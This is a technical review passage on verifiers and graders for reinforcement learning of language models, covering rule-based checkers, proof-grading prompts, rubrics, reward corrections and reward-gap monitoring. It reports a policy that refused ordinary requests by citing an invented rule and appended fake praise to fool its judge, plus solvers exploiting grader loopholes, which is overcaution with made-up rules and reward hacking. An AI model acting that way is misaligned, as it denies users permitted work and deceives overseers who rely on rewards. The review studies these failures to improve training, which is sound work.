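Strict rules can discard many correct answers. *TinyV* examined 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based checker had rejected, all written by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answering questions from a large mathematics collection. Two language models independently agreed that 38.5% of these responses were correct, and a manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so the share of correct responses that the checker rejected could be much lower or higher. Most of the checker's errors came from ordinary words in the answer, formatting and notation, not from numerical precision.

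These rejections make training less efficient. In GRPO, a question provides no training signal if every answer in its group receives the same reward. At one point early in training, the checker rejected every answer to 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language-model graders.

To recover the lost rewards, the researchers trained TinyV, a grader with 1.5 billion parameters that reviews rejected answers and outputs only "True" or "False". It added about 6% to the training time. The table shows the accuracy of two policies after training with and without TinyV.

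| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: rules only | Qwen2.5-7B: with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The largest gains were on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because rule-based checks grade them inaccurately. The other results were mixed. The researchers also trained on questions where these checks were known to reject correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set.

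The paper does not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, but it may accept some near misses, because its instructions describe a wrongly rejected answer as "essentially correct" apart from "minor discrepancies", and some of its training examples are numerical approximations. The researchers' list of wrongly rejected answers includes 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%. These differ by 2.4% in relative terms, slightly more than 14.0 and 14.3 do, but 1.27 rounds to 1.3, while 14.3 does not round to 14.0. A small model might miss this distinction and learn only that close numbers are acceptable. The near-miss test described earlier would show whether it does.

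Researchers have not settled whether false positives or false negatives do more harm in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a model grader's high recall was not enough to make its rewards useful for training on programming tasks. But the paper cautions that its results neither show that false positives are inherently worse nor contradict the benefit TinyV's researchers found.

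Strict rule-based checkers reject more correct answers outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a specially trained model grader accepted 78.7%. The difference was particularly large in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. Gemini may have accepted some near misses, so some of the answers the checker rejected may have been wrong. On general science questions, Huang and colleagues' rule-based checker recognised 47% of the correct answers. Adding a model grader improved the trained policy by 3.6 points, compared with 2.3 points in mathematics.

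### Where programs are not enough

Model graders are most useful when the answer is a complex mathematical object, such as a matrix, a set or a piecewise function. For *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, researchers at Meta and two universities collected 200 answers of this kind on which o3 and the rule-based checker Math-Verify disagreed. Math-Verify had accepted half of them, and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the two labels matched.

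| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 81.5% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.5% |
| o3 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% |

The paper mentions 13 model graders but gives results for only these nine. The set contains only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so one of them was wrong in every case and their scores add up to 100%. In these cases o3 was nearly always right, but Math-Verify's score does not measure its general accuracy.

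Math-Verify was sometimes too lenient as well as too strict. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 88 of the 93 answers that people judged wrong. Reflection also found that Math-Verify accepted some wrong answers because it mistook one kind of mathematical object for another. Reflection reduced these errors by using separate methods to read numerical and symbolic answers.

The Meta researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different graders and averaged its scores over several benchmarks. Before training, the average was 13.3.

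| Grader used in training | Mostly numerical and simple answers | Complex mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

With complex answers, only the strongest grader improved the policy much. Training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before, even though that grader had agreed with people on 82.7% of the difficult cases. With mostly numerical and simple answers, the best model grader was less than two points ahead of the program, so a developer gives up little by letting a program make the final decision about numbers.

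## Making graders check the reasoning

A program can compare two numbers, but it can't tell whether one step of an ordinary written proof follows from another, so a model grader has to judge that. A developer can try to improve the grader's judgement by changing its instructions, the material it receives, or its training. A fall in false positives is only an improvement if the grader still accepts most sound solutions.

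### Stricter prompts

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and two leading commercial ones on olympiad proofs that people had already graded. The models saw neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A grader that gives every proof the same verdict scores 50%.

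Across three general prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the commercial ones, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The open models also gave less consistent verdicts when they graded the same proof three times.

Naik and colleagues read some of the false positives from GPT-OSS-120B and found that the model sometimes repeated the flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes rationalised it by inventing the missing justification. One prompt aimed at these failures tells the grader to act as a strict marker who knows little mathematics, to demand a justification for every non-trivial claim, and not to fill in gaps itself. The grader must work through the whole proof a few sentences at a time, quoting them and then analysing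 them. Quoting should make it harder to grade a repaired version of the proof, because the grader has to work from the written words.

This was one of 12 prompts that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced in an automated search. Another uses the grader's tendency to repair proofs. It instructs the grader to attempt a repair and to reject the proof if it needed one. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error. The model can therefore find most of the errors with the right prompt.

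But an error counted as found if any one of the 12 prompts exposed it. The strictest prompt alone exposed 108 errors, and at least one prompt rejected 37.3% of sound proofs. A grader that required a proof to pass all 12 prompts would reject at least that share of sound proofs.

A different strict prompt separates two kinds of fault. A critical error breaks the argument, for example by inferring from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a step whose conclusion may be true. The grader ignores everything that depends on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes that step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. It must not repair either fault, and it accepts the proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

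*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared this prompt with one that forgives small omissions. It used 204 competition proofs, most of them flawed, and took the majority of five verdicts on each proof. The table converts the results to proofs accepted per 100 sound proofs in the set.

| Grader | Prompt | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
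|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | forgiving | 100 | 337 |
| Qwen3-30B | errors and gaps | 87 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | forgiving | 99 | 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | errors and gaps | 45 | 3 |

The strict prompt removed about four-fifths of Qwen3-30B's false positives, but the model also rejected 13% of the sound proofs. The prompt removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's false positives, but that model rejected more than half of the sound proofs. Naik and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-5.2, whose balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points with this prompt. Stronger models may find more small gaps to object to.

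Checking each step separately had a similar effect. On another set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B accept a proof only if every step passed. The share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 74% to 89%, but the grader accepted only 36% of the sound proofs, down from 79%. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

A prompt that is strict on a fixed set of proofs can still fail when a model revises its proofs in response to the grader's objections. The errors-and-gaps prompt comes from a system that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built to solve olympiad problems in this way. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's grader gave full marks five times in a row to its solutions to 28 of 30 hard problems. A separate grader with a reference solution judged most of those solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues attribute this to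 a loophole in the first grader's prompt that the solver had learned to exploit during the exchange.

### Combining prompts

Naik and colleagues then searched again, this time for the set of prompts with the best balanced accuracy. The resulting grader evaluates each proof 12 times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. One specialised prompt, for example, checks the conditions of every theorem used, and another checks whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. The grader accepts a proof if it gets at least 8 favourable verdicts out of 12.

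The strict marker prompt is not in this set, so the gains are not evidence that its ban on filling gaps helps. Some of the chosen prompts tell the grader to accept gaps that are trivial to fill and to reject a proof only for a serious flaw.

On ProofBench, the set of proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, the combined prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The model gave the same verdict three times on 92.0% of the proofs, up from 76.8%. On a set of 1,000 olympiad proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with the combined prompts accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer of the flawed proofs (5%) but rejected more of the sound ones.

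Added strictness alone does not explain this improvement, because both error rates fell in the open models. The ProofBench result is better evidence than the result on the 1,000 proofs, because the researchers had used some of those proofs to choose the prompts. The variety of prompts also mattered. Merging all the instructions into one prompt worked only about as well as an ordinary prompt, and running the best single prompt 12 times did not match the combination of different prompts.

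The drawback is cost. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with more than five million answers, would need more than 60 million gradings.

### Training on human verdicts

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B as a grader, using about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The reward was 1 if the model's verdict matched the human label and 0 otherwise. Training removed most of the difference between the forgiving prompt and the errors-and-gaps prompt. With the forgiving prompt, the trained grader accepted 95% of sound proofs in the 204-proof set, down from 100% before training, while the number of flawed proofs it accepted fell from 337 to 80.

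A second test was less encouraging. The researchers collected solutions to 19 hard competition problems, half of them with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. The figures below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Solutions accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 67% | 17% |
| Wrong final answer | 44% | 10% |

Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the grader became much stricter without becoming clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the extra rejections may be justified, because a solution with the right answer can still have faulty reasoning. But if the grader had learned to check the mathematics, its acceptance rate should have fallen by a larger proportion for wrong answers than for right ones.

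Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader mainly learned to recognise a poor style of proof, such as one with missing justifications. Superficial features do help predict the labels in this corpus. A rule that rejected every proof for a problem mentioning a triangle, and accepted other proofs only if they contained three dashes in a row, was right 65% of the time on the test set, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry and some of the best provers used dashes to separate sections.

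### Rubrics for each problem

Another remedy is to give the grader a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must contain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* developed such rubrics from a study of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Four people examined solutions by a small Qwen model trained on final-answer rewards and sorted the faults into six types.

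| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then suddenly the right answer | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
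| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

To study miracle steps, the researchers made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that the model could sometimes produce the answer without deriving it, perhaps because of its training data, and jumped to that answer when the derivation failed.

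The grader works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem. The rubric targets the six faults and should allow any valid method.
2. Gemini scores sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics.
3. A model with 4 billion parameters learns to reproduce Gemini's scores, writing an analysis of the whole solution before it gives a number.
4. During training, the policy's reward is this score divided by 10.

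The researchers used F1 to measure how well the rubric grader detected right answers with faulty reasoning. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that were faulty with the share of faulty solutions that were flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. The rubric grader scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small model that had only a general list of faults and 0.38 for a process reward model. Among solutions with the top score of 10, 17.6% were faulty. F1 does not show how many sound solutions the grader marked down.

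The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with the rubric reward and once with a final-answer reward, then gave each policy 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. The share of problems with at least one sound solution was 62.6% with the rubric reward and 26.7% with the final-answer reward. The rubric reward also reduced miracle steps and cut the number of unchecked conditions from 232 to 113.

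Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged which final solutions were sound, so the policy might have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly, whether or not they are sound. A human check found no sign that Gemini's judgments were biased towards the rubric-trained policy. The share of problems with at least one right final answer, which does not depend on Gemini's assessment of the reasoning, also rose from 57.9% to 83.9%.

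The method still needs a strong teacher. The researchers discarded problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, so the method can't easily extend to problems beyond Gemini's ability. They also did not compare the rubrics with direct scoring by Gemini, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics and how much from the teacher. The grader stays fixed while the policy improves, so it may score valid methods too low if they were not in its training data. The policy could also find kinds of errors that the grader misses.

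Rubrics do not help every grader. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had two people grade the resulting 48 solutions. Giving models a reference solution and a rubric made their grades agree better with the human grades on average. But on one geometry solution that deserved 2 points out of 7, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 1.9 without these materials and 7 in all 16 attempts with them. The model had marked key steps as false or unproven when it graded without the materials, but with them it gave full credit for a claim listed in the rubric because the solution stated it.

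Mahdavi and colleagues also had mixed results. On ProofBench, a rubric reduced the number of flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B accepted by more than a quarter, without making it reject any more sound ones. On the 204-proof set, the rubric did not help. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two very hard problems, and all 7 had critical errors. Giving it a reference solution did not fix this.

### Arguing for different grades

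A grader that settles on a generous grade early can use the rest of its reasoning to justify it. To counter this, Ospanov and colleagues' method, MABGrader, prompts the model separately for each grade from 0 to 7 to write the strongest case for that grade. The same model then rates how well each case fits the solution, from 1 to 5.

The ratings vary, so some cases need more than one. To decide which case to rate next, the method uses a standard algorithm for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. In round *t*, it picks the grade *g* with the highest value of

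$$\hat\mu_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

Here *μ̂*_g is the average rating so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *N*_g is the number of ratings. The second term favours grades with few ratings, and *c* sets its weight. The main tests used 16 ratings per solution, enough to rate all eight cases once and the most promising ones again.

One solution defined a graph between people and individual cupcakes instead of segments of cupcakes, which made its later use of a theorem meaningless. The human grade was 0. Gemini 3 Pro graded the solution 16 times in the ordinary way and most often gave it 6, because it deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for the steps that relied on it. When the model had to defend a 6, it claimed that the student "implicitly corrects" the error midway through the proof, which nothing in the solution supported. The winning argument, for a grade of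 0, was simply that the later steps depended on the broken definition.

The table compares MABGrader with the majority of 16 ordinary grades. Bias is the average number of points above or below the human grade. Agreement is 1 when grades are identical and about 0 when they match no more often than chance. The two human graders had an agreement of 0.76.

| Model | Bias: majority | Bias: MABGrader | Agreement: majority | Agreement: MABGrader |
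|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.15 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +0.34 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.98 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Some of this change is added strictness. Qwen3.5-27B went from nearly two points too generous to one point too harsh. When the cases for two grades are rated equally, the method chooses the lower grade. This rule alone produced the right result on another solution, where the model rated an algebraic error equally convincing as a harmless slip and as a real gap.

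Stricter grading does not explain all of the improvement, however. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ordinary correlation with human grades rose from 0.52 to 0.63, and subtracting the same amount from every grade would not have changed that correlation. The evidence comes from only 48 solutions to six problems, and the method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

The arguments seem to matter more than the bandit algorithm. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating all eight cases five times each gave an agreement of 0.56. The full method gave 0.57 with fewer ratings.

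In a simpler variant, Dang and colleagues prompt the grader to stage a debate within one response, in which one character objects to every slip and another can argue that a step is standard practice. They report that such prompts do somewhat better than conventional ones, but see the main benefit as finer control over the grader's behaviour. Their system also takes doubtful claims out of the proof and asks fresh copies of the model to prove each claim and its opposite. This would test a false claim that a function is never negative, like the one ProofGrader treated as a minor omission, without the polished argument around it.

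Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of several judgements often identified the mistake, so they had the model compare complete judgements and choose the best one. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B accepted about a third fewer flawed proofs, but the share of sound proofs it accepted also fell, from 99% to 91%.

### Rewarding the right reasons

A grader rewarded only for correct verdicts earns as much for a lucky guess as for finding the real fault. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether graders give the same reasons as people when choosing the better of two responses to a request. The researchers took cases in which human experts had explained their choice, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate, specific reasons.

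The grader lists its reasons, and another model scores how well each one matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count in only one match, so a single vague remark can't get credit for matching several human reasons. For each case, the total score of the best set of matches is divided by the number of human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average of these results over all cases.

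In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the human expert. o3 noticed that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini praised the preferred response's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters", and matched none of the expert's reasons. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4.

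Wang and colleagues then trained graders with GRPO and multiplied two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so the grader gets nothing for good reasons if its verdict is wrong. The reward for reasons is higher when the grader lists the reasons that match human ones early. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the grader's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. At those positions, the share of the grader's reasons so far that match is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Adding these and dividing by four gives 0.60. If the grader's first three reasons had matched instead, the reward would have been 0.75.

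Training on verdicts alone had reduced rationale consistency. The combined reward reversed the decline and raised consistency from 25% to 37%. It also produced more accurate verdicts than verdict-only training, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 points on another, where accuracy reached 82.0%. Stricter grading can't explain these gains, because a grader that has to choose between two responses can't reject both.

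The results may not carry over to deciding whether a proof is valid. People often give incomplete reasons for preferring a response, so the reward can penalise a grader for noticing something true that the experts missed. A grader can also learn to write the expected reasons without using them to reach its verdict. Training a grader this way on proofs would require expert descriptions of the errors. Kong and colleagues' benchmark has such descriptions, and they matter because GPT-5.5 rejected many of the benchmark's invalid proofs without correctly identifying what was wrong.

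## Correcting the reward during training

Better prompts, rubrics and training reduce a grader's errors but do not eliminate them. A developer can adjust the rewards to account for the remaining errors, adapt the grader to the policy, or monitor training for signs that the rewards no longer reflect real progress.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.20. The difference is 0.75, whereas a perfect grader would produce a difference of 1. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, *J*:

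$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use *J* to predict whether a policy can learn from a faulty grader. They assume that errors are random, so the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, correct answers become more probable. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

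In versions of GRPO that do not divide by σ, random errors shrink the signal to *J* times its normal size. With the division, the share of the signal lost depends on how difficult the question is. If half the policy's answers are correct, the example grader reduces the difference in advantage between correct and incorrect answers from 2.00 to 1.52. If only a tenth are correct, the same errors reduce it from 3.33 to 1.68, which is about half of the signal.

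To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
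| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, and σ may explain why. At the initial accuracy, a grader that rejects 70% of correct answers rewards about 4% of all answers. The rewards vary little, so σ is small and the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is about 1.56. A grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards 74% of all answers, so σ is larger and the difference is only 0.68. This calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard.

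Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors affect only the speed of learning as long as *J* is positive. A *J* of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps needed. Their runs were too short to show whether the slower policies catch up, and other evidence suggests that they may not. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computation. El Mansouri and colleagues show mathematically that errors lower the final accuracy when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, as is common with GRPO.

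### Subtracting the expected error

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula can correct the observed reward *r*:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the example grader, a reward of 1 becomes 1.07 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.27. On average, correct answers then receive 1 and wrong answers receive 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, which leaves the advantages in standard GRPO unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace GRPO's divisor σ with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In a version of GRPO that does not divide by σ, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on word problems from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain they found with a real grader.

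The correction uses one pair of error rates for each grader, so it cannot change which answers in a group training favours. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the false-positive rate that the correction subtracts. The correction then multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

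Some of the gains may also be due to chance. In one experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues applied the formula without changing the divisor, which should have had no effect. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 3.7 points with one grader and rose by 0.8 with another. In the same experiment, the full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points, both less than the apparently random 3.7-point drop.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of correction and an alternative that requires only the false-negative rate (FNR). One weighting that needs only the FNR gives each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong answers an average weight of −*J*, so training discourages wrong answers as long as *J* is positive.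 To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected.

Both methods improved on uncorrected training, but the alternative learned faster and stayed stable with more errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The largest gain therefore came from correcting a checker that was too strict rather than too lenient.

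### Why the correction fails for near misses

The formula assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose instead that the example grader accepts 90% of near misses, which are a tenth of the wrong answers. It must then accept about 12% of the other wrong answers for its overall false-positive rate to be 20%.

| Answer | Accepted | Average corrected reward | True reward |
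|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Near miss | 90% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Other wrong answer | 12% | −0.10 | 0 |

The corrected reward for a near miss is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.75, or about 0.93. The average over all wrong answers is still 0, as the formula guarantees, but a near miss receives almost as much reward as a correct answer. The alternative weighting has the same problem. It gives near misses an average of −0.05, compared with 0 for correct answers and −0.75 for all wrong answers.

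Updating the error rates during training does not solve this. If the policy's only remaining wrong answers are near misses, the false-positive rate is 90% and *J* is 0.05. The formula now gives near misses the right average reward, but it turns a reward of 1 into 2 and a reward of 0 into −18, so a few rejections would dominate the updates. If the grader accepts every near miss and every correct answer, *J* is zero and the formula fails, as would any other calculation on the rewards, because both kinds of answer always receive the same reward.

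A developer could use a separate error rate for each distance from the reference answer. But this requires a program that measures the distance, and that program could reject the near misses itself. For faulty reasoning, the developer would need a way to recognise the fault, which the grader lacks.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They do describe a related failure. When researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, Cai and colleagues' alternative did not help, even with the true error rates.

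In *FAPO*, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a generative grader to locate errors in solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. Training puts more emphasis on reliable reasoning in its later stages. The researchers report more correct answers, more reliable reasoning and more stable training, without longer solutions. The method depends on the grader detecting flawed steps, so a grader that excuses them would weaken it.

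### Training the grader on the policy's answers

Instead of correcting the rewards, a developer can train the grader on the kinds of answers it will have to judge. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, did this at Meta with a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B:

1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard mathematics problems.
2. GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect.
3. The larger model Qwen3-32B learned to reproduce these labels through GRPO, reasoning in writing before each verdict. Its training set contained 18,774 examples, balanced between correct and incorrect answers.
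4. The trained grader then supplied the rewards for the policy, without seeing reference answers.

The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

| Grader | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4% |

The trained grader produced the policy with the best average across the five competitions, although the policy trained with the prompted Qwen3-32B did better on one of them. Graders trained on another model's answers became more accurate on those answers but did not produce better policies, which supports training the grader on the policy's own answers. The grader also has to be capable enough to benefit from this training. Training Qwen3-1.7B to grade its own answers left its grading accuracy near 57%.

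Whitehouse and colleagues trained the grader only on answers from the starting policy and did not update it as the policy changed, so later answers may contain errors that were not in its training data. Retraining the grader on newer answers could help, but Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments with small classifiers suggest that the training data should also include older failures.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more targeted version, in which researchers trained a grader to reject short texts that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during policy training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. A new search still found texts that the retrained graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

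Neither experiment measured near misses or excused reasoning. For near misses, a program could label the policy's numerical answers to give the grader many examples. Labels from a lenient model would teach the grader the same leniency.

### Graders that reason before judging

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that give only a score. Researchers at Meta and Yale used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores for answers to general requests, then used these models as graders for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

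Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum reward from its own grader, but the reference judge's scores for the same policies differed greatly. In the table, agreement measures how closely a grader's scores matched the reference judge's before policy training, with 100 meaning identical scores.

| Grader | Agreement | Policy's scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell late in training |
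| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | showed similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Policies exploited non-reasoning graders of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although exploitation began later with larger graders. Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome. The two graders with agreement near 86 had opposite effects, apparently because only one had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

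The reference judge's high scores resulted partly from deception. One Llama policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as an essay on good habits, by citing a rule it had invented. It then marked the end of its response and added an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The judge kept giving high scores even after they rewrote its prompt to counter this strategy.

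The strategy also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. A grader that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may share its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the grader can fool the judge too.

The study does not test numerical leniency or the grading of mathematical reasoning. Written reasoning could help a grader calculate that 14.0 differs from 14.3 by more than rounding allows. It also lets the grader excuse the difference, much as DeepSeek-R1 excused Henry's solution by supplying the missing subtraction.

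### Monitoring the reward gap

A developer who cannot remove the errors can still check whether the policy is learning to exploit them. The following procedure combines published practices and is not an established standard:

1. At regular intervals, take a random sample of the policy's latest answers.
2. Mark each answer with a trusted check that plays no part in the reward.
3. Subtract the average true reward from the average grader reward.
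4. If the gap widens by more than a limit set in advance, stop the run and examine the wrongly accepted answers.

The gap has a simple interpretation:

$$\text{gap} = \text{share of answers wrongly accepted} - \text{share wrongly rejected}$$

The two kinds of error can therefore cancel out. If the grader wrongly accepts 10% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 10%, the gap is zero. So a developer should record both shares, and count near misses and faulty solutions separately.

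In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, monitoring would have revealed gaps of roughly 31 and 46 points for the two main policies trained with a tolerance of 0.1. A steady gap is harder to interpret. Zhang's leaky programming tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but had little effect on accuracy, so the developer should also check whether the true reward is still rising.

A small sample can miss growth in the gap between a grader's wrong acceptances and its wrong rejections. If a grader wrongly accepts 10% of all answers and wrongly rejects 2%, the gap is 8 points. A sample of 200 answers measures that gap to within about 5 points (at 95% confidence), and a sample of 1,000 to within about 2. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, checking 1,000 answers every 100 steps would cover about 2% of the answers.

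*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks at apparent progress, the cases where the reward is higher for the trained policy's answer than for the earlier model's. It measures the share of those answers that a stronger judge classes as reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the reward gains come disproportionately from hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues apply a similar idea to rubrics with their wrongly credited share.

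For reasoning, a person may have to do the trusted check, because a stronger model can have the same weaknesses as the grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that using a group of graders can reduce the quirks of individual models but not the biases they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

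Stopping training early has some experimental support. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of reward hacking substantially improved results with a standard reward model. It also worked better than penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. The experiments used Llama 2 7B on general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, so they did not test mathematical grading.

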